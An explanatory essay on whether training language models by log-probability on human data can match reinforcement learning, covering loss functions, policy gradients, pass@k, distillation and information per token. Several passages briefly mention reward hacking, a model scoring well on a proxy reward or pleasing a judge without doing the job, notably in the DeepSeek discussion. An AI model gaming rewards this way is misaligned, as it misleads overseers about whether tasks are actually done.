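# Log-Probability on Human Data as a Training Target, and Whether It Can Compete with Training on the Task Itself

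## The two training targets and the doubt about the first

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Developers train these models in two broad ways. In likelihood training, they adjust the model to give high probability to things that people wrote or did. In task training, they let the model attempt a task, score its attempts, and adjust it to raise the scores. Current chatbots have generally had both, in that order. How far likelihood training could get on its own is an open question, and many researchers doubt that it could match task training.

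Safety is one reason to ask whether imitation can compete. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a simple reason to think imitation is safer, though he suspected the overall difference was small. His reason was that a model copying people will not deliberately do what they would not have done, while a model trained for reward may find inventive and harmful ways to earn it. If imitation can also match task training in ability, developers can have that safety without building weaker models. Otherwise, competition will push them towards training for reward.

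### Log loss

Suppose a model reads a text one word at a time and, before each word, spreads its probability over everything that might follow. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did follow, added up over the text:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the word at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (Real models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The arithmetic is the same.)

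If a model predicts the sentence "The kettle boiled" one word at a time, giving "The" a probability of 0.2, "kettle" 0.01 and "boiled" 0.5, the three losses in natural logarithms are 1.61, 4.61 and 0.69, which add up to 6.91. The three probabilities multiply to 0.001, and minus the logarithm of 0.001 is also 6.91. Lowering the log loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole text, which is why this is called "likelihood training". The change in loss depends only on the ratio between the new and old probabilities, so doubling the probability of "kettle" to 0.02 lowers the loss by 0.69, exactly as much as raising "boiled" from 0.5 to 1. The loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a word appears that the model gave zero probability.

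No model could bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero, since nobody could know that a sentence starting with "The" would be about a kettle. It is therefore hard to tell from the loss alone when a model is performing badly in an absolute sense. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an early wiki note on scoring an imitator by the log-probability of the human's actual answer, lists this among the drawbacks.

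Several kinds of training minimise this quantity. Pretraining does so on a vast body of text, most of it naturally occurring data, which people produced for their own purposes. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as choosing, from all models of a given kind, the one that assigns the highest log-probability summed over every token of every training sequence. The result is a base model. Supervised fine-tuning does the same on a smaller set of prompts, each paired with a reference response. These responses are often demonstrations, which people write to show the model how to do the job. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) writes the loss on a prompt $x$ with reference response $y^\star$ as $-\log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x)$, where $\pi$ stands for "policy", the field's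 term for a model viewed as choosing actions.

Behavioural cloning is the older name, from robotics and self-driving cars. An engineer records an expert at work, notes the state $s$ the expert was in and the action $a$ the expert took, and trains a model to minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The sum runs over the $N$ recorded moments, each with its own state $s_i$ and action $a_i$, so this is the average log loss per action. The same loss applies when the expert is not a person and the actions are not words. *LM-GRASP* (2026), for example, uses it for scheduling problems, where the state is a partial ordering of jobs, the action is the next job, and the expert is a search procedure. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that next-token prediction is a special case in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token,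 and each action appends that token to the text. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that the most basic version of behavioural cloning instead counts the actions the model gets wrong. Log loss is the usual choice in practice, but some results about one loss do not carry over to the other, which matters when reading the older literature.

### Expected reward and the policy gradient

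Task training starts from a score. Someone fixes a set of prompts and a rule that turns any response into a number, the reward. Training then raises the average reward of the responses that the model itself produces. For language models this is nearly always reinforcement learning (RL), and Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, boil the many algorithms down to a single loop:

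1. Draw some prompts from a collection.
2. Have the model generate several responses to each.
3. Have an outside source, human or program, label the responses good or bad.
4. Adjust the model using the prompts, responses and labels.

When the labels come from people's judgements, usually by way of a second model trained to predict them, this is RL from human feedback (RLHF). When a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a maths answer with the known one or running a test suite on some code, it is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In either case the objective is the expected reward,

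$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response drawn from the model, and $R(x,y)$ is its reward.

The basic way to climb this objective is the policy gradient. In words: generate a response, look at its reward, and shift the parameters so that the same response becomes more likely next time, by an amount proportional to the reward. As a formula,

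$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\bigl(R(x,y) - b(x)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. Leave $b(x)$ aside for a moment. Why the logarithm? The slope of the expected reward is the sum over all possible responses of $R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and nobody can add up all possible responses. But calculus gives $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the sum into an average over responses weighted by how often the model produces them. So a handful of the model's own attempts gives an unbiased estimate. The estimate also never requires the slope of the reward itself, which is why the reward can be something as blunt as "the tests passed".

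The term $b(x)$ is a baseline, a number that does not depend on the response and is subtracted from the reward. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that raw rewards fluctuate a lot and make training unstable, and that subtracting a baseline removes some of this noise without biasing the estimate. The natural choice is the model's average reward on that prompt. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a correct attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. If it never solves the problem, the rewards and the baseline are all zero, and the model learns nothing from it. Davis and Recht emphasize that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no refinement of the algorithm will help.

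The log-probability of a response appears in both kinds of training. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient in which the responses come from a fixed dataset and the weight is always 1. Wu and colleagues rewrite the log-loss update as if the model had generated the responses itself. The reward is then 1 for reproducing the reference response exactly and 0 for everything else, and a factor of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ compensates for how rarely the model would generate that response. Even a response that reaches the right answer in different words gets a reward of 0. The two updates therefore differ in who wrote the text and what determines its weight.

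Even if training worked perfectly, the two objectives would produce different models. If 60 per cent of the writers in the data answer a question correctly and the other 40 per cent all make the same mistake, log loss is lowest when the model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and the mistake with probability 0.4. A model that always answered correctly would have infinite loss on this data. Expected reward is highest when the model gives only correct answers. Davis and Recht's analysis implies that if there are several correct answers, how the model divides probability among them makes no difference to the expected reward.

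### Three claims inside the doubt

Likelihood training does carry a promise about tasks, even though no reward enters into it. Rohatgi and colleagues give it in a compact form. Take any measure of quality $r$ between 0 and 1, such as whether a proof is correct. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrators}}[r] - D$$

where $D$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the model's distribution of outputs is from the demonstrators'. If the model is able to represent what the demonstrators do, then $D$ shrinks as the data grows. A sceptic can accept every word of this. The complaint is that the promise is pegged to the demonstrators' level, and that a real model, which has limited capacity and has to predict a great deal besides the task, may never get $D$ small where it counts.

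People who voice this complaint often mean different things by it. Fix a task with a score, and suppose that the models under comparison have had similar resources. The doubt could then be any of these:

1. *The unaided claim.* A model trained only by log loss on human data, and simply asked to do the task, scores lower than a model trained only on the task's reward.
2. *The elicitation claim.* It scores lower even with the best elicitation, which means any way of getting better behaviour out of the fixed model without further training: a well-chosen prompt, many samples, a procedure for selecting among them.
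3. *The top-up claim.* Adding task training to a likelihood-trained model always pays.

On the 60/40 question, the perfectly trained imitator is right 60 per cent of the time when asked once, while a task-trained model is always right. But if the user asks the imitator 101 times and takes the most common answer, that answer is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the proportions were reversed, so that most writers made the mistake, voting would lower its accuracy. The user would then need another method, such as a prompt that makes the text look like the work of a careful expert, or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. So the unaided claim can be true of a task when the elicitation claim is false, but the reverse is impossible, because plain asking is one of the methods elicitation can use.

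The unaided claim has its own problem when the task involves language. A model that has never trained on human text produces gibberish, which earns no reward, so the loop that Davis and Recht describe has nothing to learn from. Purely task-trained models do exist in games, where a beginner playing at random sometimes wins. For writing or programming, the realistic rival is a likelihood-trained model with task training on top, so the top-up claim is the one that matters in practice.

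However, the top-up claim is too strong if taken literally. Wu and colleagues observe that supervised fine-tuning is the only viable option when the data contains only good demonstrations and there is no reward model to score anything else. Task training cannot help when nobody can say what a good result is. The claim is worth debating only for tasks with a usable score, where it is partly about compute. Voting over 101 samples may match a task-trained model on accuracy, but the sampling has to be repeated for every question, whereas the training is done once.

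### Two senses of "competitive"

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, January 2023) drew this distinction between ability and cost. It proposes that developers use language models as pure predictors and steer them by choosing what the prediction is conditional on, for example the output of a human researcher. It argues that such a plan can reduce risk only if its "alignment tax", the disadvantage of choosing the safer option, is not too large. That tax can be lower ability or higher cost.

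*Performance competitiveness* concerns whether the model, if developers succeed in getting the one they want, would be powerful enough to compete with other AI systems that might exist. *Implementation competitiveness* concerns how hard it is to get that model. A proposal fails here if it is significantly harder to carry out than the alternatives, for instance because of the compute or data it needs. Hubinger and colleagues also include overhead in using the model. The unaided claim and the elicitation claim are mainly about performance competitiveness, while the top-up claim involves both kinds.

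Ease of implementation does not obviously favour the sceptic. Foster and colleagues note that a behaviour is often simple to demonstrate even when a reward for it is hard to design. They add that imitation removes the need for exploration, the resource-intensive process of trying things to find out what works, so training tends to be more stable. Wu and colleagues likewise list heavy computation, careful tuning and the need for an explicit reward among RL's practical drawbacks. Hubinger and colleagues observed that pretraining took the vast majority of the compute that went into large language models, and guessed that fine-tuning mostly targeted capabilities the model already had. If so, a developer who stuck to prediction would give up little. They were more guarded about performance, expecting careful conditioning to remain competitive up to roughly what a group of highly capable people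 could do under ideal conditions, and to fall behind beyond that.

### How the question arose

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that copying people was already the dominant way to train machine learning systems, although few researchers thought of it that way. Object recognition systems copied the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copied translators, and transcription systems copied transcribers. The main exceptions he saw were reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, though he noted a recent result on playing Go by copying experts. He worried more about the approach's competitiveness than its danger. As systems grew more capable, he wrote, these techniques "may simply stop working and so be replaced or augmented".

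Christiano then helped build the augmentation, working on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. On 25 January 2023, a couple of months after ChatGPT came out, he published a defence of that work. One criticism was that RLHF had sped up dangerous progress by making AI more profitable. He answered that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that "imitation learning works nearly as well", though he expected RLHF to matter more over time.

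Readers immediately objected, citing ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that he had seen only modest differences between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. He thought ChatGPT's effect would have been very similar with supervised training on good dialogues. The comparison is weaker evidence for imitation than it sounds because, as another commenter explained, OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 on the model's own outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. The model was therefore copying outputs already selected by human ratings, and the commenter was willing to call the procedure a type of RL.

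Christiano's remark also applied only to demonstrations collected for the purpose, not to naturally occurring data. He was much closer to the sceptics on plain prediction of web text, writing in the same thread that if it were a good way to get things done, people could do it, "but probably it isn't".

Since then the leading laboratories have spent heavily on RLVR. Their spending shows that they expect task training to improve results on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, but it doesn't show whether the training gives models new abilities or makes them more efficient and reliable at what they can already do. The older judgements are also dated, because they were about RLHF, where the score comes from human preferences. Those judgements, Hubinger and colleagues' guess about fine-tuning and Christiano's "nearly as well", appeared within a week of each other.

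## What evidence would bear on the question

Most published scores do little to settle the dispute because the models differ in size, data and training target all at once. Five comparisons would be more informative. The table lists the results that a sceptic and a defender of likelihood training should each expect.

| Comparison | The sceptic expects | The defender expects |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture and compute, different training target | The task-trained model wins clearly | Scores are close wherever good human data exists |
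| A likelihood-trained model with its best elicitation, against the same model after RL | RL stays ahead, and solves problems that no amount of sampling reaches | Most of the gap closes |
| The RL budget spent on more or better demonstrations instead | Gains are small and soon level off | Gains are about as large as RL's |
| Both kinds of training at several model sizes | The gap holds or widens | The gap narrows as larger models fit the data better |
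| Tasks for which little human data exists | Imitation fails, while RL works if someone can score the attempts | Imitation carries over from neighbouring tasks, and RL also struggles because it has few successes to reward |

Board games allow a fairly clean version of the same-compute comparison. In language, RL cannot begin from scratch, so researchers have to start both sides from one base model and vary the later training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a similar comparison. Two models were trained from the company's base model. R1-Zero had only RL on questions with checkable answers, while V3 had supervised fine-tuning and then RL. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero got 77.9 per cent right on a single try and V3 got 39.2 per cent. This favours the sceptic only weakly, because V3 also had some RL and DeepSeek did not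 set out to give the two models equal compute.

Spending the RL budget on demonstrations instead requires a way to compare compute with expert time. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. This took a lot of compute, but for each maths problem people had to supply only a question and its answer. Demonstrations take little compute and a great deal of expert time, so the result will depend on how the two are weighed. It will also depend on the quality of the demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human-written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. A developer could test this by paying experts to write down their false starts and checks along with their solutions. If a model trained on those records caught up with RL, the earlier gap would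 be due to the old demonstrations rather than log loss.

Comparisons across model sizes are easy to misread. Suppose an imitator's error rate falls from 40 to 20 to 10 per cent as it grows, while a task-trained model's falls from 20 to 10 to 5. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, as the defender will point out, but the imitator still makes twice as many mistakes at every size. On a benchmark with a maximum score, the gap in points always shrinks once both models are good, so a fair report would also give the error rates.

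### pass@k and its trap

The elicitation comparison often relies on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

At a success rate of 1 per cent, pass@100 is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. Only a user with a reliable checker can achieve that rate. A user who cannot tell which of the 100 answers is right has to pick one, and a random pick is right 1 per cent of the time. Voting will rarely help when the right answer is this uncommon.

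The difference is large in practice. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and a fix counts as correct if it passes tests hidden from the model. *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) lists scores for Qwen 3 Coder of 33.2 per cent on one try and 67.4 per cent for pass@100. A perfect way of choosing among the 100 attempts would add those 34 points. A programmer with an unsolved bug usually has some tests, but not the kind the benchmark uses, which came with the finished fix.

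A model's average score on a benchmark with one try per problem doesn't determine its score with many tries. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 5 per cent of the time. They score 50 and 5 per cent with one try, but 50 and over 99 per cent with 100 tries. The second model is far more useful to someone who has a way to check the answers, but nearly useless to anyone else.

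Luck can also produce a high pass@k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1000 of about 63 per cent. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94 per cent of the time. A high pass@k at large $k$ is therefore better evidence of ability on code or formal proofs, where a random answer almost never passes.

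Pass@k is useful for testing whether a base model can reach a solution at all, and researchers have used it this way on reasoning models. To test the elicitation claim, the experimenter has to select among the base model's answers with a method the user would also have, and should apply the same method to the RL-trained model. Selection also helps RL-trained models. When DeepSeek took R1-Zero's most common answer over 16 attempts, the model's AIME score rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent.

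### Choosing what to measure

RL works best when a program can check the answer. Tests with such answers are also easy to run, so much of the evidence comes from tasks on which RL should do well. How DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero compare depends heavily on the test. R1-Zero scored far higher on AIME, but on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges replies to general requests, V3 scored 70.0 per cent and R1-Zero 24.7. On Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, V3 scored 49.6 and R1-Zero 12.2. They were almost level on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek had left mathematical proofs out of its RL data because they are hard to grade, and it reported that reliable rewards for writing are hard to build.

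Even where a reward exists, it may be only a proxy for the task. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on V3's judgements between pairs of answers, which it collected using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that also uses a model as judge. The final round of RL for R1, DeepSeek's finished model, used this reward among others, and R1's Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3. R1 may have become more helpful, or better at pleasing that sort of judge, and we can't tell which from the score. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing the job. A fairer test would compare the model before and after this round on something neither version had trained on, such as blind ratings from people who do the work.

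### Task training hidden in the demonstrations

*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports a 32-billion-parameter model that solves 62.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified after supervised fine-tuning alone. This supports the defender less than it appears to, because the 313,000 demonstrations came from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model that Alibaba had trained with RL on coding tasks. Fine-tuning on them is distillation, which passes on the effects of that task training even though the smaller model only learns to imitate.

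To build R1, DeepSeek had R1-Zero attempt each problem several times and kept the readable attempts that reached the right answer. It then had V3 tidy them up and fine-tuned the base model on the results. This fine-tuning was ordinary likelihood training, but the reasoning in the data came from a model trained with RL, and DeepSeek had used an automatic check to select the examples.

*SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) went further by skipping general pretraining on human text. It trained small models from random parameters on 1.76 million recorded sessions, mostly of coding agents at work. A model with 22.8 million parameters, not counting those that store its vocabulary, solved 3 of 91 tasks from an easier part of SWE-bench Verified, and one with 905 million solved 34. Chai describes the method as having no teacher, meaning that no larger model guided the training directly, but other models had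 produced the behaviour in the recordings.

These results count against one version of the doubt, that log loss is simply the wrong target for producing a competent agent. If it were, it would have failed on these recordings too. The results don't show whether records of people at work would have been as good. To test that, a researcher would need demonstrations that no task-trained model helped produce, directly or indirectly.

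### Model output in ordinary web text

Even a base model no longer learns only from text written by people. DeepSeek pretrained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, yet it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also noted that the maths and code in the data had exposed the model to a lot of worked reasoning, which helped it produce plausible attempts for RL to select from. Contamination can therefore make imitation look stronger, while also giving RL a better starting point.

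For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector over 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for pretraining. In the July 2026 sample, 10 per cent of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. The detector flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which gives a rough idea of its false-positive rate. By early 2026 it flagged 9.4 per cent of .com pages, but still only around 1 per cent of .edu and .gov pages. Pew Research Center, which ran the study, cautions that the archive probably underrepresents sites behind paywalls and logins.

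Estimates that count only new material are higher. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite analysed 65,000 web addresses and found that AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024 and that the two have been roughly level since. Search Engine Journal reports that Graphite put the AI-generated share of new English-language articles at 49.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. It also cites an academic estimate that 35 per cent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. None of these figures is the AI-generated share of an actual training corpus, because developers filter the web and give some sources more weight than others.

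Developers also add model-written text deliberately, often in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected material. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies using models to rewrite web pages as tutorials and in other formats. In its worst case, only 0.057 per cent of the rewritten documents shared a run of ten words with a benchmark question, so leaked test questions are a minor worry there. The purpose of the data matters more for this debate, since a developer who picks a format because it raises benchmark scores is doing a mild form of task training by hand. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) presents a mid-training recipe for models that will later become agents. A base model that has been through such a stage cannot be treated as equivalent to one trained on naturally occurring data, even though both were trained only on likelihood.

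### Models trained only on old text

One remedy is to train on text from before a cut-off date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens, with a cut-off of 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents similar models for Polish text from before 1918. It also lists model families with recent cut-offs, such as ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. A cut-off just before ChatGPT's release would be the most useful here, because it would keep modern code and science but exclude nearly all chatbot output.

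The much older cut-offs are better suited to the comparison on tasks with little human data. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same architecture and compute. They tested pairs of old-text and web-text models on writing short Python programs, with a few examples in the prompt and 100 tries at each problem. The old-text models did far worse, although they improved slowly with size. Their only correct programs were one-liners or small changes to the examples. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

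Poor transcription is also a handicap. Levine and colleagues found that training on text scanned by conventional software was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and about 70 per cent as efficient after simple cleaning. Some later text also slipped into the training data, and talkie learned from it about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The chat version is even less of a pure imitator of the period, because its developers used one Claude model to judge its replies and another to generate conversations for fine-tuning. After this process, a smaller version wrote in listicles.

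In *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer known as ricdomolm fine-tuned the base version of talkie and its modern twin on 100,000 recorded attempts by software agents to fix bugs. On a set of 446 SWE-bench tasks, talkie solved 4.48 per cent on a single try and its twin solved 5.75 per cent, or about 20 tasks against 26. Web pretraining, with all its code, helped surprisingly little here, although both scores are so low that a larger difference could be hard to see. The demonstrations came from models, so this is distillation again. The experiment did not include RL, but it has made an RL comparison feasible, because the fine-tuned talkie now succeeds often enough that RL, with the test results as reward, would have something to reinforce.

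## How much of the training signal concerns the task

A model trained on records of people at work has to predict everything in them, including the phrasing, layout and typing errors. Much of the doubt about likelihood training comes from this. If most of the log loss is unrelated to the task, a model could lower its loss for a long time without getting much better at the task.

Take a written solution of 500 tokens in which a single token decides whether the answer comes out right, say a plus or minus sign in the third line. At first the model gives the correct sign a probability of 0.5, and training raises this to 0.99. If the model handles the other 499 tokens well enough, its success rate goes from 50 to 99 per cent. The loss on the solution falls by

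$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} \approx 0.68\ \text{nats}$$

A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural, and equals about 1.44 bits. Spread over the whole solution, the fall in loss is 0.0014 nats per token. If the model instead learns the writer's style, such as a preference for "hence" over "so", and this saves 0.01 nats per token, the total loss falls by 5 nats, over seven times as much, but the model solves no more problems than before.

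So the loss is a poor measure of progress on a task, but log loss can still teach the sign. The update pushes each correct token up in proportion to one minus its current probability, so a sign at 0.5 gets fifty times the push of a token already at 0.99. Every solution with the correct sign pushes the model toward that sign. The worry is that the sign competes with many other uncertain tokens for the model's limited capacity, and that a developer who watches only the loss can't tell which of them the model has learned.

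Real solutions contain more than one such token, but not many. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions trained with RL on checkable problems, SimpleRL and DAPO, which are named after their training recipes. When given the same text, SimpleRL and the base model had almost identical next-token probabilities at over 98 per cent of positions. For DAPO and the base model, the figure was over 83 per cent.

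The team then let the base model write solutions to AIME 2024 problems, but took the next token from the RL version wherever the two disagreed strongly. About 38 swaps per solution, under 4 per cent of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8 per cent to 25 per cent, the same as SimpleRL's. Matching DAPO's 44 per cent required about 280 swaps, or just under 8 per cent of the tokens. In the reverse experiment, inserting about 29 tokens from the base model into SimpleRL's solutions reduced accuracy to the base model's level. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar replacement experiment. Choosing tokens by how far RL had raised or lowered their log-probability, which accounts for direction as well as size, needed the fewest swaps.

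By this measure, roughly one token in 13 to one in 26 matters on AIME 2024, so one in 500 overstates the dilution. But these tokens are harder to spot than a minus sign. Most of the base model's choices at these tokens looked reasonable to a human reader but still made the solution go wrong, and the team could find them only by comparing the base model with the RL model.

### Fiddly details

Hubinger and colleagues raised capacity as an objection to their own proposal. They noted that to do well on log loss, a model has to predict a lot of "fiddly details", such as which synonym a writer will choose or how they will format a list. Predicting these details uses capacity that a competing model trained for the task could use on the task.

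Their first reply was that such details are easier to predict than the larger content of a text, so the gains from them run out first. Once the model has learned to write "hence", it can't save those 5 nats again, and the 0.68 nats for the sign make up a larger share of the remaining loss. This is convincing for grammar and formatting, but less so for the minor facts in web text, such as the names of reserve goalkeepers. Each is easy to learn, but there are so many that a model could keep lowering its loss by memorising them until it ran out of capacity. Other details are random, such as which of two equally suitable synonyms a writer chose. These take up no capacity, because there is nothing to learn, but they add noise to the updates.

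The other reply was that a precise prompt removes much of the uncertainty. If the prompt makes the format and voice clear, the model can use more of its computation for the substance, provided it is able to reallocate computation this way. This helps while the model is answering, but it doesn't free the parameters that training has already filled with trivia. Hubinger and colleagues expected the overall handicap to be small, but they had not measured it.

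An older experiment gives some idea of how much prediction requires besides competence. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages of web text, showing them the right one after each guess. The players averaged 29 per cent accuracy over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 scored 56 per cent on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model, beat every player. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made over 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, all scored between 26 and 32 per cent. In a second game, people estimated how likely one candidate token was compared with another, and they did worse than GPT-2-small.

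Yet people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, even where the choice doesn't affect coherence. The gap in the first game shrank considerably when they counted only tokens that were whole words, so some of it may come from how models split text into tokens. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won by storing more general knowledge, and that a good predictor could still be bad at planning. The experiment shows that a model can predict text better than people do and still write less coherently, but the same may well not be true between two models of the same kind trained on the same sort of text.

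### Bits per token and bits per attempt

The quantity of feedback is also an argument for log loss. Likelihood training gives the model feedback on every token, while a pass/fail reward gives it one piece of feedback after the whole attempt, however long the attempt is.

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates how much a language model can learn from each token in pretraining. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from seeing the next token. A model that knows how common each token is has about 11 bits left to learn, and one that can also use the context has about 3, which Ord takes as typical of most of pretraining. As a check, he notes that GPT-4 had about $10^{12}$ parameters, or $3\times10^{13}$ bits of storage, and trained on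 about $10^{13}$ tokens, which makes 3 bits of storage per token. This check is loose because it measures the model's storage capacity, not how much information the model stored.

For RL, Ord starts from DeepSeek's R1, whose first version used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem and a later version 23,000. At one bit per attempt, training on such problems yields less than 0.0001 bits per token. Longer tasks yield even less per token. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens, including both those it read and those it wrote, on each task in one of its test suites. Ord guesses that a million written tokens would be reasonable for tasks at the limit of such a model's ability. If the only feedback is whether the attempt succeeded, RL on these tasks yields under one bit per million tokens, or roughly a millionth of what pretraining yields for the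 same computation.

Even one bit is a best case, because a result that the model could have predicted carries less information. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits}$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. If only one answer is correct, showing the model that answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, while telling it whether its own answer was right provides an average of $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. The two amounts are equal at $p = 1/2$, and the difference grows quickly as $p$ falls below that.

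| Success rate | Bits from a pass/fail reward | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

Some writers on AI assume that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute. If so, most of the progress from hopeless to competent happens at the success rates in the lower rows, where RL learns almost nothing. This is the strongest point in the argument from quantity.

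Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less. Partial credit could raise the number of bits per attempt, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few. He also notes that some bits are more valuable than others. It is nearly always useful to learn whether an attempt succeeded, but rarely useful to learn the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

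According to one estimate that circulated in July 2026, RL may contribute only 0.01 per cent of the information even if it takes up half of a model's training compute. (Ord's figures would put it nearer 0.003 per cent for attempts of 10,000 tokens.) The bolder conclusions drawn from this estimate were that RL would account for a similarly tiny part of the change to the model's weights, unless the learning rates were very different, and that today's models therefore owe most of their abilities to imitation. This calculation depends only on the flow of information, unlike a related argument based on how far each stage raises the probability of success.

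The weakest inference is from the amount of information in a training signal to the size of the change in the weights. The reward sets only the sign and size of the policy gradient update, but the update draws on every token of the attempt and can change billions of parameters. One bit of information can therefore change the weights about as much as a training step on a document of the same length. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) did find that supervised fine-tuning changes the weights much more than RL does, but the changes from fine-tuning were largely redundant. Deleting some of them at random hardly affected performance, while deleting part of RL's changes clearly lowered it. The size of a change to the weights is therefore no better a guide to its importance than the number of bits in the signal.

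### Whether bits measure ability

The usual reply to the argument from quantity, which also appeared in July 2026, is that RL's few bits all concern the task. Pretraining supplies far more information, but nearly all of it is about other things and acts as noise for the task. This would explain why RL can bring large gains within a few dozen steps when in theory it should be hopelessly slow. It would also explain why RL needs a strong base model, since a few bits about the task can improve a model that can nearly do it but can't teach a model language from scratch.

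The reward's one bit measures success at the task, but the update it produces also changes tokens that don't affect success. When the model gets a 500-token solution right, the policy gradient makes all 500 tokens more likely, including every "hence" and "so". Suppose that success depends only on one plus or minus sign, that the sign and the 499 other tokens are all fifty-fifty choices, and that the steps are small. Each attempt pushes the sign the right way, since a success makes the correct sign more likely and a failure makes the wrong one less likely. Each of the other choices gets a push of the same size in a random direction. It takes many attempts for these random pushes to become small relative to the sign's movement. After 100 attempts, the sign has moved 100 steps towards the correct choice, and a typical other token has drifted about 10 steps one way or the other. After 10,000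 attempts, the figures are 10,000 and about 100.

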